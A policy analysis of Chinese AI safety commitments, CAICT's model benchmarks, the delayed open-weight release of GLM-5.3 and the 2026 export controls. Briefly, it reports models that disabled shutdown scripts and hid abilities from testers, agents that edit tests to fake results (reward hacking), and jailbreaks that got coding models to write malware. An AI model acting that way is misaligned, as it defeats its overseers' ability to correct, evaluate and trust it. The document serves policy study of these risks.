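Companies can pledge to address a risk long before a standards committee drafts a standard on it. The AIIA collected safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies in December 2024, and CAICT, the MIIT institute that leads the alliance, also tests their models. The companies promised most of what a careful developer would do, but they did not promise to hold back a model that proved too dangerous. CAICT's tests now nominally include severe risks, but it has published few results on them and usually doesn't name the companies whose models did badly.

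### What 17 companies promised

The companies endorsed the commitments on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, Huawei, a ByteDance subsidiary, the security company 360, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom. They did not include Moonshot AI, which had recently released a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1.

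The table compares the six promises in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 mostly Western companies made at a May 2024 summit in Seoul. The comparison draws partly on *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

| Subject | AIIA, December 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
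|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | A named leader, a specialist team and self-set risk "baselines" | Similar structures, plus red lines for dangerous capabilities |
| Model testing | Expert attacks on the model before each release or update | Similar, with a focus on severe threats |
| Data protection | Detect tampered training data; encrypt user data and limit access | Less detailed |
| Infrastructure | Regular simulated break-ins and an incident plan | Less detailed |
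| Transparency | Disclose capabilities, limits, risks and safety measures | Similar |
| Research | Study risks in new fields such as agents and robots, and share findings | Similar, without the same emphasis on agents and robots |

Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, because some of the wording is identical. Singer also thinks China often launches its own version of an international initiative before joining the original, because an initiative with Chinese roots has more legitimacy in China.

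Singer's comparison, which describes both documents as promising tests for severe threats, overstates how well the AIIA's testing promise covers frontier risk. The AIIA asks developers of large models to prioritise general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A developer could thoroughly test whether its model gives bad medical advice, never test whether it can break into a hospital's network, and still reasonably claim to have kept the promise.

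The promises on data and infrastructure are the most concrete, because an auditor could check whether a company encrypts user data or has an incident plan. Many of these promises overlap with graded protection, which companies already have to follow. Good infrastructure security would also make a model's weights harder to steal, although the commitments do not mention weights.

The commitments also call for "appropriate safety measures" when a company releases an open-source model, though each company decides for itself what is appropriate. The Seoul commitments don't specifically address open-source releases, an issue that matters more in China because many leading developers there publish their weights.

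China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against treating the pledge as evidence that China and the West now worry about the same risks. It interprets the pledge largely in terms of content security and notes that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to China's AI safety standards. The word *anquan* allows that interpretation, but the commitments do not list forbidden topics or mention socialist values. Most of them would fit into an ordinary company's security policy, so they are probably better evidence of concern about faulty products and data leaks than about politics or catastrophe.

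### Risk thresholds and the promise to stop

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their most capable models. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said they had also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks (ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*). The AIIA commitments contain no equivalent.

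The commitments include a promise to set safety risk baselines "proactively". The English version describes these baselines as "realistic", while the Chinese is closer to "baselines that meet actual needs". A company does not have to publish its baseline, and the commitments do not specify what it should do if a model falls below one.

Suppose a developer finds, shortly before release, that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If it signed the Seoul commitments, it should already have decided how much help is too much, and it should withhold the model if it can't reduce the danger below that level. If it signed only the AIIA text, it should have a responsible manager, a test result and a written process for dealing with the problem. It would be hard to show that a developer bound only by the AIIA text had broken its commitments if it added some safeguards and released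 the model anyway.

Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to the government because it wants AI to lift the economy and was trying to show that it would not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies. It may also simply be much easier for 17 competitors to agree on having a safety team than on when to cancel a product.

However, the Seoul commitments left the signatories to settle the thresholds by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to Concordia AI, that summit produced no concrete safety protocols, so each company has had to choose its own thresholds.

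Compliance has been uneven too. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published a framework, but it could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had put theirs into practice. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, though Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by researchers who had studied CnAISDA, reported that none of them had fulfilled the commitments by the second half of that year.

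That record weakens any claim that the Seoul commitments control dangerous models while the AIIA commitments do not. But outsiders can at least accuse a company of crossing a threshold it has published, and the AIIA's signatories have given critics much less basis for such accusations.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for developers of general-purpose models. It sets red lines and early warning signs for dangers including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, and the two organisations tested 18 models against them. The framework shows that Chinese experts can write explicit thresholds, but the laboratory can't make the AIIA's members adopt them.

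### The July 2025 framework

CnAISDA released a new version of the commitments on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CAICT led the work and presented the text with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state research institute. The first five promises stayed the same, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference.

The sixth commitment changed most. Under CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), companies should assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and prevent its abuse in "high-risk scenarios". This is a step towards frontier safety, because the 2024 version treated such risks mainly as a research subject. But the 2025 version defines neither term and drops the earlier references to agents and robots.

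The drafters could easily have been more specific. The framework does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even though Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), who heads CAICT and is secretary-general of the AIIA, warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI to make them.

A seventh promise commits companies to take part in international discussions on AI safety, share methods for assessing risks, and help the public learn to use AI. This suits CnAISDA, whose main work is representing China abroad. At the same session, Huo Fupeng (霍福鹏), who runs a centre under the state economic planner, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI called this the first public confirmation by an official. Singer and colleagues thought the government's backing probably had more to do with its international aims than its domestic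 ones.

Observers disagree about whether DeepSeek took part in the second round. AI Frontiers described it as conspicuously absent, but Concordia AI reported that a new CAICT and AIIA website showed five companies joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek.

The two accounts may describe different things. In the framework's preamble, the members of CnAISDA, which are universities, laboratories and research institutes, launch the commitments. The framework doesn't list any companies. DeepSeek and the other 16 companies could therefore still be signatories of the 2024 commitments without having endorsed the 2025 wording, so it is unclear which companies, if any, have accepted the new promise on high-risk abuse.

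The five newcomers were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, and Moonshot was still not on the list.

### Pledges on agents

In early February 2026, before most Chinese agencies had reacted to OpenClaw, the AIIA returned to the subject of agents with a separate set of commitments, which 13 companies signed. After the OpenClaw episode, the alliance concentrated on the cloud providers that host agents, collecting their best practices and testing their security. Concordia AI described cloud providers as the alliance's main means of influence. This focus is sensible because a few large companies can change the default settings for many users.

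Other associations have started similar work. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on how AI agents handle personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud service Volcengine and 27 other companies were among the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

That is more than twice as many signatories as the AIIA's agent commitments had. One possible reason is that the Personal Information Protection Law already sets duties on personal data, with large fines, so signing the pact adds little to what a company must already do. No similar law requires companies to keep agents under control.

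### What signatories have disclosed

CAICT followed up on the 2024 commitments by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying them out, including how their safety teams were structured and which datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk, and gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as examples. Both documents link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, so CAICT was encouraging something closer to the Seoul model than the commitments the companies had signed.

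In July 2025 the new website carried only brief summaries of 43 common practices, about seven for each of the six promises. Concordia AI found them fairly generic and could learn little from them about any particular company. CAICT may have received much more in private, but a customer or researcher could not tell from the website whether a company had a serious safety team or had only given an existing manager a new title.

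There seems to be no public case of the AIIA naming a signatory for breaking a promise or removing one from the list. The commitments contain no procedure for doing either, and they set no deadlines. They leave oversight to "all stakeholders", who can't oversee much without company-level information.

Western pledges have had the same problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines promises that American developers made to the Biden administration. It recommends that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that outsiders can verify. CAICT has disclosed in very general terms how companies meet their commitments, but has done little publicly to make those disclosures verifiable.

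### Cheap talk and ministry pressure

The commitments may have little effect on what companies do. Companies gave up nothing to sign, the promises are vague on the points that would constrain them most, and none has visibly faced consequences for ignoring them. CnAISDA also can't inspect companies. AI Frontiers reports that in 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

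Singer replies that a pledge means more in China when a ministry is behind it. MIIT guides the AIIA, and industry initiatives usually follow the government's priorities. As a precedent, Singer points to AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials, which made recommendations and wrote a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020. Singer says these became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the 2024 commitments also become the basis for rules, a company that ignored them would have to catch up under a regulator's deadline.

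The precedent shows that a pledge can become a rule, but not that companies follow the pledge in the meantime. Those earlier rules also covered products the CAC already wanted to control, and it has much less to gain from tests for loss of control.

MIIT took part in the campaign against apps that broke privacy rules, which showed that it can put real pressure on technology companies. It has not publicly used that power to back the AI commitments, and it does not run the filing process that determines whether a chatbot can launch.

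The alliance has its own reasons to be lenient. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, which all signed the commitments, were among its council vice-chairs in 2019, so to enforce them the AIIA would have to discipline some of its most important members. CAICT also needs companies to volunteer for its tests and send it information, and some might stop if it published an embarrassing comparison.

The effect of private pressure is harder to judge. CAICT's request for details gave company safety staff a reason to ask managers for a budget, and few executives would want to return a blank form to an MIIT institute. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, observed that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. If so, companies should respond to a request from an institute like CAICT, but there is a danger that they will do only what it asks.

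The promise to test models by attacking them goes beyond what the law requires. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, links to an interview with Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), a law professor in Beijing. According to the interview, Chinese rules do not require regular tests of this kind for frontier models and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reporting to the government. But outsiders cannot tell which signatories test every new model before release.

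The ministry link probably makes the commitments stronger than a purely private pledge on matters where CAICT asks specific questions. But CAICT has had little to ask about severe risks, because the companies promised so little on them. In July 2025, CAICT announced that it would promote the new framework through disclosure and testing. Testing could be more valuable than disclosure, since a company can't pass a good test just by describing its practices well.

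### CAICT's benchmark before 2026

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for comparing models, in April 2024. CAICT works with the AIIA, which helps bring in developers. The first version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. It also had test topics called "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025). These topics relate to loss of control, but a question-and-answer test is a poor way to study it. A model that has learned to give safe answers about seeking power might still disable a shutdown command when working as an agent.

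When Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025, CAICT was still releasing results every quarter, while the other two had not been updated since January 2024 and December 2023. CAICT's main published rounds are below.

| Round | What CAICT tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 7 language models and 9 that also handle images, under attacks such as prompt injection | Scores without company names |
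| 2025 | Invented answers ("hallucinations") in 15 models | All 15 had a rate above 10% |
| July 2025 | Safety of 15 open-source coding models | 1 "controllable", 3 low, 9 medium and 2 high risk |
| Early 2026 | Agents that run on phones and other devices | Little harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse dangerous tasks |

The results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations, but CAICT also published tests of coding models. Ding missed these at first and concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, which he later corrected. The range of published tests was still narrower than in 2024, as Concordia AI also found, but the coding tests were probably more useful for frontier safety than anything CAICT had published before.

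CAICT tested nine coding models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the full results, published that November. In one set of tests, the models had to write a program from a description. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced methods to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. In another set, testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, and the models resisted in 53.7 percent of cases.

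The filing standard, by comparison, requires a model to refuse 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. The two figures come from different kinds of test, and CAICT was deliberately trying to break the safeguards, but they suggest that a model could pass the filing and still give the public fairly useful help with writing malware.

CAICT named the three companies but mostly did not attribute scores to them. Only four of the 15 models did better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. The results do not support the same conclusion about Zhipu or DeepSeek.

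Anonymity makes companies more willing to submit models and avoids giving attackers a list of the weakest ones, but it also removes most of the commercial pressure on developers. A bank choosing a coding model needs to know which two were high risk, and their developers have less reason to hurry with repairs if customers never find out.

Some other results are hard to interpret for the same reason. CAICT reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it, but a rise from 1 to 3 percent would be a much smaller problem than a rise from 20 to 60 percent.

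CAICT did name the model it tested jointly with Ant Group, one of the signatories. It found that 6 percent of the reasoning DeepSeek's R1 wrote out before answering touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. As this test shows, CAICT looks for political problems as well as dangerous ones. CAICT acknowledges in its report that Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values, while foreign tests put more emphasis on frontier risks.

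The same report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control by a very advanced AI a "medium-low" priority because this looked unlikely in the near term, though it would be extremely severe. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, given Yu's warning four months earlier.

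That ranking looks weaker now, because in September 2026 TC260 described existing models that had disabled shutdown scripts and hidden their abilities from testers. These behaviours are not catastrophes, but they make it harder to treat loss of control as a distant problem.

### Version 2.0 and the missing frontier results

CAICT had already widened its plans by then. On 10 February 2026 it released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which kept the three original areas and added three more:

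- frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields;
- safety in particular sectors, such as energy, finance and transport; and
- the safety of agents and the platforms they run on.

On paper, this covers most of what the AIIA commitments leave out. A CAICT test for deception could make the vague promise on frontier risks more concrete, because a signatory would either have passed it or not.

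The first results under the new version covered agents on phones and other devices. They are relevant to misuse, because an agent that won't write a threatening message may still carry out a harmful instruction. But they do not measure whether an agent would deceive its user or resist being switched off.

In March CAICT invited companies to register for another round of tests in June and July, to be followed by certificates and published results. Ding highlighted tests of coding models, smartphones, development platforms and automated agent security, and a test of how much coding an AI can do on its own. According to Concordia AI, the tests planned for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0, and it was unclear when CAICT would cover the rest.

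The coding tests produced the clearest frontier results CAICT has published. They measure whether a model will write malware, not whether it can break into a defended network by itself. By spring 2026, CAICT had published no systematic results under the new version on deception, loss of control, or help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had already tested for some of these risks in 2025.

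Another problem is that registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects its model to do badly can stay away. Certificates also give companies a reason to choose tests they are likely to pass. A smartphone safety certificate may help sell phones, but companies seem much less likely to take a test of whether a model deceives its supervisors so that they can advertise a pass, especially if a failure might attract a regulator's attention.

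### A second benchmark under MIIT

In July 2026 another MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. It argued that existing frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standard testing platform to help with compliance. The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

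The centre plans to combine human review with stress tests and automated fuzzing, or feeding a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures. Among other things, it aims to reduce hallucinations and data leaks and to stop "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Better resistance to jailbreaks would help prevent severe misuse, because someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will probably have to get past a refusal first.

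But the new benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as GB/T 45654, the standard the filing test is based on. The centre may well have taken its list from that standard. If so, the benchmark would test the same content and rights risks more rigorously but leave out weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which CAICT had added to its own benchmark five months earlier.

MIIT would then have two institutes testing the same companies' models. Developers with limited staff will probably prioritize whichever benchmark helps them with a filing or a government contract, which would favor one built around the filing standard's 31 risks.

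## Releasing strong open-weight models: GLM-5.3 and other developers' decisions

Under the AIIA commitments, each company decides for itself which safety measures are appropriate when it releases an open-source model. Z.ai, the Beijing developer that signed the commitments under its Chinese name, Zhipu, faced this decision in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. It withheld the weights for two weeks and then published them. Z.ai does not seem to have cited any Chinese standard, industry commitment or regulator as its reason. In October the government proposed export controls that would give officials a formal say in such releases, although they plan to approve most of them automatically.

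### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments.

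In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the leading American models at finding known flaws. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) pointed out that the model was worse than the best of them at turning flaws into working attacks. But this was also where it had improved most over its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". Both versions used the same base model, so the whole improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. Z.ai had wanted some improvement, since it had the model practise cyber tasks during training, but it seems to have got more than it planned.

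The company worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, including Qi An-Xin and a Tencent laboratory. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that they found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in the main operating systems for phones and computers. ChinaTechNews calls this work red-teaming, which normally means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but these flaws were in other people's software. The results show that the model is useful to defenders and provide little evidence of how well it resists misuse. To test that, the partners would have had to try to get the model to produce attacks, retrain it to weaken its refusals, and try again.

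ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections that Z.ai said it had added. One system screens risky requests, another monitors the model's work, and the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The first two probably run alongside the model on Z.ai's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The refusal training comes with the weights, but further training can weaken it. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release.

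The delay therefore probably did more to give software makers a head start than to make the published model safe. That head start was also short for more than 2,000 flaws, because companies have to write and test each fix, then get customers to install it.

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the company had used the time for a comprehensive safety evaluation. Z.ai does not seem to have said what results would have led it to delay the release further or withhold the weights.

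The licence allows people to run the model on their own machines, retrain it and use it commercially. An organisation has to go through a security review only if its annual revenue is above 10 billion US dollars and it wants to offer GLM-5.3 to outsiders as a service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the licence as MIT, a standard licence with almost no conditions, but KIberblick says it is not. ITHome attributes the revenue rule to a Z.ai manager.

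A revenue threshold is a strange way to control hacking, because it applies to the largest cloud companies, which already have security departments, and leaves out small companies and criminals. It may be intended more to stop large rivals from selling Z.ai's model. The hardware requirements are a bigger obstacle for casual attackers. KIberblick put the minimum at 217 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, although an organised group could rent a suitable server.

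### Why Z.ai waited

Z.ai said at the time that it delayed the open release because the model's abilities had advanced faster than its safeguards, and this is the best-documented reason. A researcher at Concordia AI told ChinaTechNews that this was the first case they knew of in which a Chinese laboratory publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying an open release, and called it a sign that risk management was becoming more sophisticated.

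But the wait was fairly ordinary. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the British and American government testing bodies' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That is a planned gap of 11 days, compared with 14 for GLM-5.3. If the Concordia AI researcher is right, Moonshot had not publicly attributed its gap to safety. Z.ai may therefore have given up only a few days, so the case is weak evidence of how much a Chinese developer would sacrifice for safety.

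Z.ai also had foreign examples to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software. Z.ai's restriction of access to selected partners looks similar, but the American restrictions were meant to last, while Z.ai dropped its own after two weeks. On 17 August, while Z.ai was still withholding the weights, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with these capabilities. Z.ai still released the weights on schedule.

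The announcement was also good marketing, because customers take a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking as a sign that it is very capable. News reports immediately compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's best models. Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders and launched a programme in which a GLM model scans open-source projects for bugs. It could cite the example of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, which had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards prevented American models from helping.

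Official pressure is the hardest motive to assess. In early July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that the officials were considering restrictions on both closed and open-weight models. They also discussed treating the theft or leak of model technology as an offence under the National Security Law. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reported that the three companies at the meeting were Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance, and that the options went as far as barring public releases.

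In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that some analysts thought regulation might soon change. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggested that the government might introduce "tiered governance", with different rules for models of different risk. Z.ai therefore had a good reason to show it could restrain itself, whether or not any official asked it to.

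Still, no public evidence shows that an official ordered or requested the delay. The reported discussions were about limiting foreigners' access to advanced models, and a two-week delay barely limits it. An order would more likely have led to a longer delay or a closed release.

The evidence does not show how much each motive mattered. Z.ai's own judgement probably explains why it delayed GLM-5.3 in particular, while the other motives may explain why it announced the reason so openly. The delay was consistent with the AIIA's promise to test models before release and with Z.ai's earlier promises at Seoul, but a delay of one week or three months would have been too.

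### The Shanghai framework's thresholds

A developer wanting a rule for such decisions could have used the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. For each danger, it sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross. If a model is below the yellow line, its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. If the model is between the two lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who uses it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

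When the two organisations tested 18 models, none crossed a red line. The results differed by danger:

- **Hacking and automated AI research:** every model was in the green zone.
- **Self-replication and deception:** most models were green, but some reasoning models were yellow.
- **Persuasion:** most models were yellow.
- **Biology and chemistry:** the testers could not rule out that most models were yellow.

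The results are from mid-2025, and models have become much better at hacking since then. If Z.ai had applied the framework to GLM-5.3, the company's description of the model would have fit the yellow zone much better than the green one. Giving selected partners two weeks of access was close to what the framework recommends for that zone, but publishing the weights was not, because a developer cannot control who uses a model that anyone can download.

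Open-weight developers that take the yellow line seriously have to withhold their weights, whereas a closed developer can be cautious in the yellow zone and still sell its model to customers it has checked. Open-weight developers therefore have an incentive to decide that their models are still green. The biology result makes this worse, because developers often won't know which zone they are in.

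### Moonshot, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Other Chinese developers have also taken steps, but these have mostly changed their models or organisation rather than their release decisions. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had limited the help its Kimi models give with cyber offence. Moonshot did not sign the AIIA commitments, yet it went further on cyber offence than they require. Kimi K3 tied with GLM-5.3 at the top of one general ranking of open models, so the two companies were probably facing similar risks at about the same time.

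As with GLM-5.3, filters on Moonshot's own service would not limit a downloaded copy, and users could train away its refusals. Moonshot could also have avoided teaching the model these skills. That is harder to undo, because an attacker would have to supply the missing training, but it also makes the model less useful to defenders and perhaps worse at ordinary programming.

The same month, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. A department can give safety staff a budget and a manager who attends important meetings, but it changes releases only if that manager can delay them, and a company can create one without granting that power. ByteDance signed the commitments, which include having a specialist safety team, in December 2024, so the new department could be a late result of them. It could equally be a response to the labelling case against three of its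 apps in April, or to the talks about export restrictions.

DeepSeek has published work on reducing reward hacking in agents, where a model gets a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted, for example by editing the test meant to check its code. TC260 described a similar case in version 3.0 of its framework. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to fix this, because an agent that fakes its results is useless to customers. This kind of safety work is therefore more likely than testing for weapons misuse to continue without a regulator.

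Public risk assessment before release still seems to be rare. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article about Chinese developers on the Russian security site SecurityLab, reported that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Many of the 857 were probably small models or minor updates that could not do much harm, so a count of only the strongest models would be more informative. Even allowing for this, what Z.ai did in August was unusual.

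### Whether safeguards have improved

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests leading Chinese and foreign models for risks in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The platform calculates each model's risk index from its dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards, so the index can rise even when safeguards improve, if the abilities grow faster.

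An early edition, summarised in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, found that over a year, the highest index any model reached rose 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyber offence and 17 percent for chemistry. One reckless developer can raise a maximum, so these figures do not show that typical models became riskier. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every area. Those for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen peaked early in cyber offence and then fell. This decline suggests that some Chinese developers had already begun to strengthen their safeguards.

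The report for the first quarter of 2026, released in May, also found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but it found that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Both findings can be true, because a model may refuse more malicious requests than last year's model and still be more dangerous if the requests it does fulfil help an attacker much more. Part of the jump may also come from changes between the two versions of the platform. Developers seem to have improved their defences against misuse, though probably more slowly than their models' capabilities have grown, and to have made little visible progress on loss of control.

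Good safety test results mean less for open-weight models, because attackers can remove the safeguards. Testers should also measure how much work removing them takes, or assume that the safeguards are gone.

### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists 23 in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Exporters would need a licence to sell a restricted technology abroad and could not sell a banned one.

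The first two AI items MOFCOM mentioned both concern hacking. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson said attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems.

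The draft would also restrict the most advanced models in general. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, reports that a model needs to meet only one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

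GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the size limit, and its new skills came entirely from post-training. The ranking would be more likely than the size limit to cover a model like it. But a ranking measures general ability relative to competitors, so a model could drop out of the top ten, and no longer fall under this restriction, without becoming less dangerous.

The separate item on finding flaws might cover such a model anyway. It is less clear how the ban on malicious code would apply. A general coding model that can find a flaw can often write code to exploit it, and CAICT's 2025 tests showed that ordinary Chinese coding models write such code fairly readily. If officials applied the ban to every model with that ability, they would stop most exports of coding models. They more likely have specialised attack tools in mind, but a developer would want written confirmation.

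How a company takes a restricted model abroad also matters. The table follows the answers that MOFCOM's spokesperson gave to journalists.

| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Use through an API, app or website | Outside the controls on model exports |
| A light version that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Installing the model on local systems abroad | Licence needed |
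| Running it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publishing a new model as open source | Automatic licence or similar easy procedure |
| A model that is already open source | Not covered |

Concordia AI summed up the controls as "not the end of open weight". The last two rows best support this view. MOFCOM said companies in the automatic category could basically export as soon as they reported, and that it wanted to support open-source innovation. The controls came too late for GLM-5.3, whose weights had already been public for seven weeks. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the controls and the model together.

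The government also has strong reasons to keep models open. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open models earn China goodwill, attract investors and talent to start-ups, and undercut expensive American services. China's chip shortage is another reason, because a company that cannot serve many users itself can let them run the model on their own hardware. MOFCOM promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founders in July.

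Others are less sure that this will last. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* treats the controls as a possible turn away from openness. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. This seems the most convincing interpretation, because even if licences are automatic now, officials who have a procedure for approving releases could later slow it down or refuse a release.

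### Licences compared with voluntary standards

Public comment on the list closed on 15 November. There was no final version by late October, but from the day of the announcement until the revised list takes effect, companies must register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies, stating who will receive it, in which country and for what use. They have to work out for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

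Registration covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and cases where a foreign party takes control of the technology's owner. The announcement does not list open-source release separately, but an open licence lets people abroad use the technology. MiniMax seems to have concluded that open-source release is covered. Token Runner reports that on 23 October the company told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

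That was one week after the announcement. CAICT, by comparison, set a deadline for reports on the AIIA commitments, but outsiders still know little about what individual companies submitted. The two differ because the export controls rest on the Foreign Trade Law. Chinese law provides for fines, and in serious cases criminal charges, when a company exports a banned technology or exports a restricted one without a licence. A developer that ignores the AIIA commitments or TC260's framework mainly risks its reputation and its relations with officials.

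The controls can also cover releases that the filing rules appear to miss, because publishing weights for download can count as an export even if the developer offers no public service in China. But the legal obligation is to complete the paperwork, and nothing in MOFCOM's explanation requires a developer to test a model for severe risks or show that its safeguards work before it gets an automatic licence. A company could obey the controls and still publish a model more dangerous than GLM-5.3, without even a two-week wait.

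MOFCOM's reasons do overlap with the voluntary documents. Its spokesperson referred to AI's "inherent and derivative risks" and to keeping AI under human control, as TC260 does in its framework. But MOFCOM may have taken this language from Xi's July speech instead.

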